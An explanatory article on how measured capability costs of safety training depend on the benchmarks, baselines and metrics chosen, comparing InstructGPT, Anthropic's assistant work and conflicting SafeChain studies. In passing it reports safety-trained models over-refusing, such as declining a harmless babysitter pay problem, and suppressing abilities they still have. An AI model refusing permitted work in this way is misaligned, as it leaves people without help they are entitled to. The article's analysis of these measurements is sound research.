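# How the measured capability cost of safety training depends on the tasks and metrics chosen

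## What a capability-cost estimate is

The capability cost of safety training is the loss in a language model's abilities that researchers attribute to that training. Researchers also call it the "alignment tax" or the "safety tax". To estimate it, they usually give the same tests to a model before and after the training and subtract one score from the other. Published estimates range from a heavy loss to a gain, partly because researchers choose different tests, comparison models and scoring rules.

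A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. After pretraining, the model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good replies and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several replies to the same request, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the second model rates highly. Safety training is further training of this sort that aims to make the model's behaviour safer, often by teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

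A benchmark is a fixed list of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. For multiple-choice items, the score is normally accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. The tester may put a few solved examples before each item (a few-shot test) or none (a zero-shot test).

### The formula and the choices inside it

The standard estimate is

cost = score of the baseline model − score of the safety-trained model

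where both scores come from the same task set (a collection of benchmarks) and the same metric (the rule that turns answers into a number). The baseline model is whichever model serves for comparison. If it gets 70% of the items right and the safety-trained model gets 66%, the cost is 4 percentage points. A negative result means that the model improved.

Safety training can make a model worse at translation and better at logic, so its capability cost can only be measured relative to a particular set of tests. The baseline could be the raw pretrained model, the same model after it has learned to follow instructions, or a model trained identically except for the safety part. Strictly speaking, only the last comparison isolates the effect of safety training, and it requires an extra training run.

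The metric can distort the estimate more than it appears to. Many reading-comprehension benchmarks use F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "25 to 44". A model that replies "25 to 44" scores 1. A model that replies "It was people aged 25 to 44" gives the same information but scores 0.6, because only three of its seven words match. Training that makes a model wordier can thus lower its score without affecting its ability to read. Averaging many benchmarks into one number can also hide a loss on one behind a gain on another.

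### Where the idea came from

The term "alignment tax" developed in discussions of future AI systems far more capable than those of the time. It meant the extra cost, of any kind, of an aligned system over an unaligned one, where "aligned" means roughly that the system does what people want it to do. The reading list on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, goes back to a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add, and includes a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano.

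*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the earliest measurements of an alignment tax on language models. Its main test involved no safety training. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with and without a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). On two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion models better. On Lambada, a word-prediction benchmark, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but the formatting of the items changed scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues also warned that heavier interventions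 than a prompt might reduce performance more.

By January 2023, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, had defined the terms in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for the first aligned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Capability cost corresponds only to the performance tax, so a method can be slow and expensive without reducing the model's abilities.

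Leike defined the performance tax separately for each capability, with no overall total. He also proposed a second way to measure it, as the extra computing the aligned model needs when it answers to recover the score it had before alignment. If the model has to make two attempts at every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the extra computing is 30% (the post gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as extra too). Unlike a difference in benchmark scores, this measure expresses the loss in terms of money. The early experiments nonetheless reported the difference in benchmark scores.

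### The first estimates disagreed

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI made InstructGPT from the pretrained model GPT-3, at sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations and then applied RLHF. This lowered scores on several public benchmarks, an effect they called an alignment tax. To try to remedy it, they kept training the model on some of its pretraining text during RLHF, and they named that version InstructGPT.

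Their zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter model show how uneven the changes were. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last two columns give the differences from the GPT-3 column.

| Benchmark and task | Metric | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text | Cost of RLHF | Cost with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions on a passage | F1 | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 20.62 | 4.45 |
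| DROP: reasoning over a passage | F1 | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 14.45 | 12.30 |
| QuAC: a series of questions on a passage | F1 | 42.55 | 34.52 | 41.60 | 8.03 | 0.95 |
| WMT 2015: French to English | BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 14.76 | 4.64 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | accuracy | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | accuracy | 74.0 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
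| RTE: whether a conclusion follows | accuracy | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 | −14.1 | −10.5 |
| SST: positive or negative sentiment | accuracy | 89.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 | −2.2 | −0.2 |

The overall capability cost calculated from this table depends on which benchmarks are averaged. Ouyang and colleagues reported that performance fell on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation, and the model trained with plain RLHF loses an average of 13.4 points across those four. Across the four benchmarks that use accuracy, the same model gains an average of 1.7 points. Across all eight it loses an average of 6.4, but that figure combines three different metrics, and it isn't clear what it would measure. A few answers can also noticeably change the scores on the small benchmarks. RTE has 277 questions and WSC has 104, so the loss on WSC amounts to six questions.

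The baseline and the prompt matter just as much. On DROP, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss before any RLHF, lowering the score from 27.53 to 15.79. The measured cost of plain RLHF is therefore 14.45 points with GPT-3 as the baseline, but 2.71 with the fine-tuned model as the baseline. On SQuADv2, the remedied model trails GPT-3 by 4.45 points with a zero-shot prompt, but scores 69.93 to GPT-3's 69.75 with a few-shot prompt.

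Meanwhile, the contractors who rated replies for OpenAI preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also tested prompts written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. They attributed the gap between benchmark results and raters' preferences to a mismatch between public benchmarks and what customers use the models for.

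InstructGPT is an awkward starting point for a history of safety training, however, because its raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the finished model would in most cases carry out a harmful instruction. The regressions in the table therefore reflect the capability cost of teaching a model to follow instructions in the way a particular group of raters liked, and provide little evidence about the capability cost of teaching it to refuse.

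Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) came closer to a capability-cost estimate in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic had crowdworkers hold two kinds of conversation with its models. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, so that the model could learn to avoid it. The team trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on both kinds of data and averaged their accuracy over seven tests: MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (both school science), and TriviaQA.

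The small models did worse after training, with losses that Bai and colleagues called "severe". The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved on the zero-shot tests and did about the same on the few-shot tests. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which the large models did not improve. Bai and colleagues asked whether such training compromises a large model's capabilities and answered with "an almost-categorical no". They put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, but this is imprecise because each model was roughly four times the size of the one before, with none between 2.7 billion and 13 billion.

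They also gave reasons to be cautious about the pattern. The crowdworkers had talked almost entirely to 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback may have suited large models better. The multiple-choice format listed the options in the question, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. RLHF also narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so in a rigidly formatted test the trained model may be very unlikely to produce any of the valid answers.

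Model size does not explain the difference between the two papers' results, because the larger InstructGPT models lost more capability than the smaller ones. Plain RLHF lowered zero-shot scores on SQuADv2 by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. On DROP, it lowered them by 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5 points. The 175-billion-parameter model, which lost the most on both tasks, is more than three times as large as the largest model that Bai and colleagues tested.

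The task sets may explain more. Of the general benchmarks in the two papers, only HellaSwag appears in both. Most of Anthropic's seven are multiple-choice, whereas OpenAI's largest losses came on tasks where the model had to write out an answer and a formula compared it with a reference. TriviaQA, the exception at Anthropic, also asks for a written answer. This fits the idea that part of the measured loss was a change in how the models phrased their answers, but doesn't establish it, because the training also differed. On HellaSwag, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points under plain RLHF and gained 2.6 with pretraining text mixed in, so changing the training recipe was enough to turn the loss into a gain.

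### Two current definitions

Researchers still do not write the formula in the same way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the plain difference:

tax = Φ(pretrained model) − Φ(safety-trained model)

where Φ is the score on a general evaluation suite. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, study reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they define the safety tax as

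tax = max(0, J(base model) − J(safety-trained model))

where J is the average score on harmless reasoning prompts, such as problems in mathematics, coding or logic. (Some papers use "safety tax" for a different quantity again, a gap in refusal rates.) When a model gets worse, the two formulas agree. When it gets better they don't: a change like the one on RTE in the table above is a tax of −14.1 under the plain difference and a tax of 0 under the other, which matters once somebody starts averaging.

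The symbols can also be interpreted in different ways. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define their baseline as a model trained to predict text, but they ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Their estimate therefore measures the cost of additional safety training on top of the developers' own, and it can't be compared with the 2022 figures as if both started from a raw model. Their paper also lists sensitivity to the choice of benchmark as a possible contributor to the tax, alongside causes in the training itself.

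People disagree about whether a tax can be negative. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, treats zero as the best possible case. A 2024 forum post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, objected that RLHF had made leading models both safer and more useful, and that companies with little interest in safety had adopted it for that reason. One commenter defended zero as the floor, arguing that RLHF as practised rewards helpful and harmless replies together, and that rewarding helpfulness alone would probably have made the models even more capable.

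The disagreement is about the baseline. The post compares the safety-trained model with a raw one, while the commenter compares it with a model that had the same training minus the safety part. Bai and colleagues had made both comparisons two years earlier. Their large models scored higher on the benchmarks than the raw model did. But when crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained only to be helpful over models trained to be harmless as well. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to their data, which rarely showed a model how to respond well to a harmful request, but they expected some of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness to be real. The two comparisons use different metrics as well as different baselines, so they do not isolate the effect of the baseline, but they do show that the same training programme can register as a gain or a loss depending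 on how it is measured.

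## Two studies of one safety dataset that reached opposite conclusions

In February 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and two other universities released SafeChain, a set of 40,000 training examples meant to make reasoning models safer. They reported that training on it preserved the models' performance in mathematics and coding. In March, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained other reasoning models on part of SafeChain, measured an average loss of 7.1 points on three reasoning benchmarks, and wrote that this contradicted the earlier result. Both teams published their scores for each benchmark, so anyone can recalculate the capability loss with different tasks or a different baseline and see how much of the disagreement remains.

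### What the two teams did

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a safety dataset whose responses include a chain of reasoning, which existing safety datasets lacked. They drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, some disguised to get past a model's refusals. They generated five responses to each prompt with R1-70B, one of several smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, labelled all five responses safe, and then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, of which 55% answer harmless requests.

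They fine-tuned two other DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B (seven and eight billion parameters), on these examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on WJ-40K, which pairs the same 40,000 prompts with replies from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that does not write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

Three of their benchmarks test mathematics: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems) and the 2024 AIME (30 problems from an American competition). The other three test programming: HumanEval and MBPP (short tasks) and LiveCodeBench (contest problems). The models had one attempt at each problem, with greedy decoding, which means they always output the most likely next word. The models tended to repeat themselves, so the team added a repetition penalty, for programming only, which makes words the model has already used less likely.

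In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 examples from SafeChain, all undisguised harmful requests. They also built their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which every chain of reasoning is the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training the 32-billion-parameter chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked reasoning. They tested models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, using a standard testing program. The paper gives no decoding settings.

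### One set of scores, several costs

These are the accuracy scores that Jiang and colleagues published, in per cent. The last two rows show the share of responses to harmful prompts that Llama-Guard classified as safe.

| Benchmark | R1-7B | with WJ-40K | with SafeChain | R1-8B | with WJ-40K | with SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 74.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 70.0 | 83.2 |
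| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 14.5 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 40.5 |
| StrongReject (safe) | 36.4 | 95.2 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 98.1 | 62.3 |
| WildJailbreak (safe) | 49.6 | 96.8 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 62.8 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that SafeChain preserved the models' abilities on all six benchmarks and that WJ-40K damaged both mathematics and coding. The first claim is overstated, since after training on SafeChain R1-7B lost 6.7 points on AIME and R1-8B lost 3.4 on MATH-500. The claim that WJ-40K damaged coding depends heavily on the benchmark. After training on WJ-40K, R1-7B fell by 24.8 points on LiveCodeBench but rose by 23.2 on HumanEval.

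As with InstructGPT, the average depends on which scores are included. The next table gives the capability cost in points for five selections from the same scores, where a negative number is a gain.

| Benchmarks averaged | R1-7B, WJ-40K | R1-7B, SafeChain | R1-8B, WJ-40K | R1-8B, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.3 | −4.6 | 6.3 | −5.8 |
| Three in mathematics | 5.3 | 2.7 | 7.0 | −7.7 |
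| Three in coding | −2.8 | −11.8 | 5.5 | −3.8 |
| All except HumanEval | 6.2 | −0.6 | 8.7 | −5.0 |
| MATH-500 and AIME only | 5.3 | 3.2 | 8.3 | −11.6 |

For R1-7B with WJ-40K, the estimate ranges from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 2.8, depending on the benchmarks selected. With SafeChain, the same model loses points in mathematics but gains substantially in coding, so a team that tested only mathematics would have published a different conclusion. R1-8B with SafeChain gains under every selection, but its whole gain in mathematics comes from AIME, where it solved 13 of 30 problems, up from 5. With so few problems, chance alone can change the score a lot. Across GSM8K and MATH-500, it lost an average of 1.7 points.

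### Did R1-7B really fail at HumanEval?

The large gains on HumanEval start from a suspiciously low baseline. R1-7B solved 39.0% of HumanEval and 39.3% of LiveCodeBench, but it should have done far better on HumanEval, whose short functions are much easier to write than solutions to LiveCodeBench's contest problems. Safety training then raised its HumanEval score to 62.2% with WJ-40K and 63.4% with SafeChain. The replies in the two datasets are very different in style, and neither dataset was designed to teach programming, so it would be odd for both to teach about the same amount of it. Both seem instead to have removed some obstacle that kept correct code from being counted as correct.

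Answer format could explain the gap. The program that scores HumanEval extracts the code from the model's reply and runs it against tests, so a correct solution counts as a failure if the program can't find it. The repetition penalty could also explain the gap, because code has to repeat names and symbols. But the penalty applied to the trained models too, so it would explain the gap only if it hurt the original model more.

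A second measurement makes it unlikely that the models really lacked coding ability before safety training. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also used greedy decoding and measured 77.4% on HumanEval for R1-7B and 64.6% for its SafeChain version. The two studies' scores differ by 1.2 points for the SafeChain version but by 38.4 points for the original model, so a gain of 24.4 points in the first study becomes a loss of 12.8 in the second. For R1-8B, the baseline rises from 45.1% to 66.5%, and a gain of 9.8 points becomes no change.

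The higher baseline is the more believable measure of ability, because a model could hardly write working code for 77% of the problems without being able to program, while a poorly designed test can easily make a capable model score 39%. Replacing the original HumanEval scores with those from In et al., and changing nothing else, turns SafeChain's effect on R1-7B over the six benchmarks from a gain of 4.6 points into a loss of 1.6. Reading the failed answers would show whether format, repetition or something else caused the failures.

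Some researchers guard against this. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) scored GPQA with a rule that searches the reply for a letter in a fixed format, and reworded the prompt to make models more likely to use that format.

### Which model to subtract from

The scores in Huang and colleagues' main experiment allow a similar recalculation for the baseline. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

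| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

The model trained on SafeChain averages 56.3. That is 7.1 points below s1.1-32B and 15.6 points above Qwen-32B-Instruct, the chat model underneath it.

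Someone who already has s1.1-32B and is deciding whether to add safety training needs the first figure. It also matches the definition in Sun and colleagues' paper on SAVeR², which uses the reasoning model just before safety training as the baseline. Someone who uses Qwen-32B-Instruct and is deciding whether to replace it with a safety-trained reasoning model needs the second figure. Calling that 15.6-point gain a negative capability cost would be a mistake, because it would credit safety training with the gain from reasoning training. Reasoning training added 22.6 points, and safety training then removed 7.1 of them.

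The measured capability loss from DirectRefusal also depends on the baseline. It is 30.9 points against s1.1-32B and 8.3 against Qwen-32B-Instruct. The smaller loss is more damning in practice, because after two rounds of training the developer has a model that reasons worse than the one they started with. The resulting model is safer, however, with a harmful score of 0.8 compared with 16.7 for Qwen-32B-Instruct.

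Sun and colleagues write that their definition attributes the lost reasoning directly to safety alignment. A before-and-after difference can't fully support that claim, because five passes over any 1,000 examples might disturb a reasoning model, and neither team trained a control model on the same amount of harmless material. The closest substitute for a control is Jiang and colleagues' comparison of WJ-40K with SafeChain, which differ only in their replies to the same prompts. R1-7B models trained on the two datasets score 25.1 points apart on LiveCodeBench, so neither the prompts nor extra training alone can explain the gap.

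### Costs at unequal safety

s1.1-32B lost more than four times as much accuracy when trained on DirectRefusal as when trained on SafeChain, but it also became much safer. The DirectRefusal model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of harmful questions, compared with 30.8% for the SafeChain model. A reader who compares only accuracy would choose SafeChain and miss this difference.

A crude correction is to divide the accuracy lost by the reduction in the harmful score. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and the harmful score by 59.6, a ratio of 0.52. SafeChain lowered them by 7.1 and 29.6, a ratio of 0.24. (The text of the paper puts SafeChain's reduction in the harmful score at 29.1, but the scores give 29.6.) This still favours SafeChain, but it assumes that each point of reduction in the harmful score lowers accuracy by the same amount, and removing the last few harmful answers may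 well lower it more. It would be better to vary the amount of training until both models have the same harmful score and then compare their accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss of usefulness is inevitable.

Capability cost should be reported alongside the safety gain, because a method that has no effect on a model also has no capability cost. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an accidental example in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a low-memory method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before training and 58.0% after, but the share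 of safe responses also stayed the same, at 38.3%.

When Huang and colleagues trained a third party's reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, it lost 8.1 points on GPQA and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. They present this model as following the same trend as the others, but it lost capability without becoming safer.

The scores from Jiang and colleagues have the same imbalance. After training on SafeChain, R1-7B kept its LiveCodeBench score but still gave unsafe responses to 46.6% of the StrongReject prompts, compared with 4.8% after training on WJ-40K. It is hard to tell from these results whether SafeChain preserves capability better or merely has less effect on the model.

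Xie and colleagues come closer to a comparison at equal safety. They trained s1.1-7B on three datasets of about 1,000 examples each, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. On three collections of harmful prompts, the resulting models gave safe responses 99.5%, 98.4% and 98.4% of the time on average. Reasoning accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, 40.7% and 21.1%. On this evidence, STAR-1 made the model about as safe as R1-ACT did but lost less than half as much accuracy. On a fourth collection, BeaverTails, however, the models gave harmful answers to 1.2%, 17.1% and 40.0% of the questions, compared with 55.1% for the original model. By that test the three models differ widely in safety, and R1-ACT improved only modestly on the original.

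One likely reason is that training on a dataset helps most on tests that resemble it. Huang and colleagues derived DirectRefusal from BeaverTails questions, then measured safety with other BeaverTails questions and a judge from the same project. Jiang and colleagues drew SafeChain's prompts from WildJailbreak and used WildJailbreak as one of their two safety tests. They also used Llama-Guard both to select the training responses and to grade the trained models, so part of the measured gain could come from learning to produce responses that Llama-Guard rates as safe. Llama-Guard was still a reasonable judge, since in a pilot study it matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses, compared with 70.2% for a search for typical refusal phrases.

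### When the safety measurement moves too

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examined how much a verdict about safety depends on the test. They measured how training models to be better at a task affects their safety, rather than how safety training affects their capability. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets, including GSM8K and a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections.

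Whether training Llama-8B on GSM8K made it safer or less safe depended on the test prompts. The trained model gave clearly fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench prompts, but more on a set of unambiguously harmful BeaverTails prompts. Both tests used the same model and judge.

Changing the judge could have the same effect. Llama Guard checks whether a reply contains harmful material, while SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model complied with the request. As Llama-1B trained on general instructions, harmful replies became rarer between the first and fifth pass over the data, but compliance became more common overall. Both judges may be right, because a model can answer a dubious request with harmless general information. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that its safety results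 differed by around 10% when GPT-4o-mini replaced a DeepSeek model as judge.

Sometimes the safety judge is wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen-4B, after training on multiple-choice science questions, often responded to harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these harmless replies unsafe, so the model's loss of conversational ability appeared in the results as a loss of safety.

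One of their experiments directly concerns capability cost. It used SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits how far training can move a model from its existing safety behaviour. On Llama-1B, the safest SafeLoRA version scored 9.1 points lower in science than ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen-4B, the safest version scored 5.3 points higher on GSM8K and was also safer. The rest of their evidence applies to the SafeChain dispute only by analogy, because they ran the training in the other direction. But they used a version of Llama-Guard and questions from BeaverTails, and the two teams in that dispute used the same tools to measure how much their training improved safety.

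### How much of the conflict task choice can explain

MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are the only benchmarks that appear in both studies. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B lost an average of 7.1 points on these two, the same as when GPQA is included, and R1-7B lost 3.2. The choice of tasks therefore explains the opposite signs for R1-7B, since both teams found a loss on the shared benchmarks and the reported gain came from coding benchmarks that Huang and colleagues didn't use. R1-8B doesn't fit this explanation, because it gained 11.6 points on the same two benchmarks as a result of the eight additional AIME problems it solved.

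The second team used one benchmark that the first did not, GPQA. *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports GPQA scores for the first team's two models. After SafeChain training, R1-7B's score fell from 54.6% to 49.5% and R1-8B's from 44.4% to 43.4%. If Jiang and colleagues had added GPQA to their original six benchmarks, they would have reported one more loss for each model, but R1-7B's average would still have risen, by 3.2 points instead of 4.6.

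The studies differ in much more than their tasks, even though both say they trained on SafeChain.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | R1-7B, R1-8B | s1.1-32B, DeepSeek32B, LIMO-32B |
| SafeChain examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with harmless prompts | 55% | none |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
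| Safety prompts | StrongReject, WildJailbreak | BeaverTails |
| Safety judge | Llama-Guard | BeaverTails moderation model |

The most obvious difference between the studies, the amount of data, would by itself predict the opposite result. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%, so more safety data of one kind does more damage. Yet the first team's models processed 80,000 examples, counting repeats, and the second team's processed 5,000, and the second team found the larger loss. The harmless requests in the full dataset and the lower learning rate may have protected the first team's models, but nobody can tell from these two studies because they differ in all these ways at once.

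The origin of the model seems to matter as well. DeepSeek32B, in the second study, belongs to the same family as R1-7B and R1-8B. After training on SafeChain, it lost 1.0 point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggested that SafeChain disturbs this model less because a related DeepSeek model wrote the dataset's responses. The model's harmful score also improved less, from 50.7 to 42.1. The two studies thus had similar findings where their models were most alike, and the paper that named the safety tax for reasoning models found little of it in this case.

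Later teams that tested SafeChain have mostly found losses, but of very different sizes. Scores for R1-8B before and after the training, from the first team, In and colleagues and *RealSafe-R1* (2025), show how far the measurements vary:

| Source | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 86.6 | 83.2 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| In and colleagues | 72.4 | 71.6 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
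| *RealSafe-R1* | 91.3 | 90.1 | 50.6 | 40.5 |

Before SafeChain training, the model's MATH-500 score varies by 19 points between teams, far more than the training changed it for any of these teams. They also disagree on whether SafeChain raises or lowers AIME scores. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that R1-8B's average score on AIME, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA fell from 67.7% to 64.1%. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports the largest loss, a drop of about 20% in accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 after SafeChain training, even with extra reasoning examples mixed in. That team trained only a small set of added parameters, so its method also differs from the others.

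The strongest evidence that task choice doesn't fully explain the disagreement comes from In and colleagues. They tested R1-7B and its SafeChain version on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and HumanEval, and the SafeChain version's average was 10.6 points lower. In the first team's scores on the same four benchmarks, it was 4.1 points higher. For R1-8B, the first team found a rise of 8.3 points, while In and colleagues found a fall of 1.4. Both teams used the same tasks, the same baseline and greedy decoding, so the disagreement has to come from details of how they ran and scored the tests.

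A small change to the prompt can reverse the result. When In and colleagues repeated their tests with an instruction before every question to decide whether the request was harmful or benign, the SafeChain version of R1-7B scored 2.0 points higher than the original. Without that instruction, it had scored 10.6 points lower. Most of the change comes from AIME, on which the SafeChain version went from 5 problems solved to 14 and the original went from 13 to 8. Excluding AIME, the SafeChain version scored 5.3 points lower than the original without the instruction and 4.0 points lower with it.

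The size of DirectRefusal's measured effect has varied just as much, but its direction has not. Xie and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original study, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal again with the same learning rate and number of passes. The loss over AIME, GPQA and MATH-500 was 16.5 points, about half of the 30.9 in the first experiment. The GPQA score after training was almost the same in both experiments, but the MATH-500 score was 74.4%, compared with 48.8% in the first.

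Task choice therefore explains part of the conflict, probably most of it for R1-7B, but not all of it. AIME, which is tiny, and HumanEval, whose baseline is in doubt, contribute most to the disagreement. MATH-500 scores are steadier in most of the studies. I compared MATH-500 scores before and after SafeChain training in six cases covering R1-7B, R1-8B and s1.1-32B, using results from the two original papers as well as In and colleagues and *RealSafe-R1*. Five showed losses of up to 4.2 points, and one showed a gain of 0.2 points. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports a much larger drop of about 20% on GSM8K and MATH-500.

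## Why safety training costs more on some tasks than on others

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models the same safety training and found that the loss in accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. The training used 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests and half harmless. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the training. CSQA contains multiple-choice questions about common sense, and MATH contains competition problems harder than those in GSM8K.

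| Model | MMLU | CSQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 → 67.8 | 80.5 → 80.8 | 91.0 → 24.2 | 67.4 → 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 → 46.3 | 73.2 → 60.8 | 87.4 → 20.8 | 44.4 → 19.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 → 38.5 | 59.1 → 49.8 | 27.8 → 11.6 | 8.0 → 4.4 |

Qwen lost an average of 0.2 points on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and CSQA, and 53.7 points on the two in mathematics. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety training spares knowledge and damages reasoning, because the two pairs of benchmarks also differ in what the model has to write. The prompt told the model to output a single letter and nothing else for MMLU and CSQA, but to solve the mathematics problems step by step.

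Cai and colleagues printed a few of the failed answers. In one problem, a lake has 45 frogs, a second lake has 20% fewer, and the task is to find the total. A safety-trained model replied 66 without showing its working (the total is 81). On a problem about an internet bill, it gave the right number, again without working. On a problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, it apologised and declined to answer.

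Cai and colleagues describe the missing steps as a collapse of reasoning, but their examples don't establish that. A model that stops writing out its steps will get many long problems wrong even if it can still do every step. MMLU and CSQA could not have revealed the change, because their prompt forbids writing out steps. The change in format probably doesn't explain all of the losses for Llama and Mistral, because both also lost between 8 and 13 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

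### Damage, suppression and changed format

Safety training can lower a benchmark score in at least three ways. It can make the model lose knowledge or skill that the task needs. It can suppress an ability the model still has, as when the model refuses to do a sum it could do. It can also change the format of the answer. Sometimes the new format lowers the score even though the answer is no worse, as when a wordier answer lowers F1, and sometimes it makes the answer itself worse, as in the frog problem.

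A tester can tell these causes apart by trying to bring the score back.

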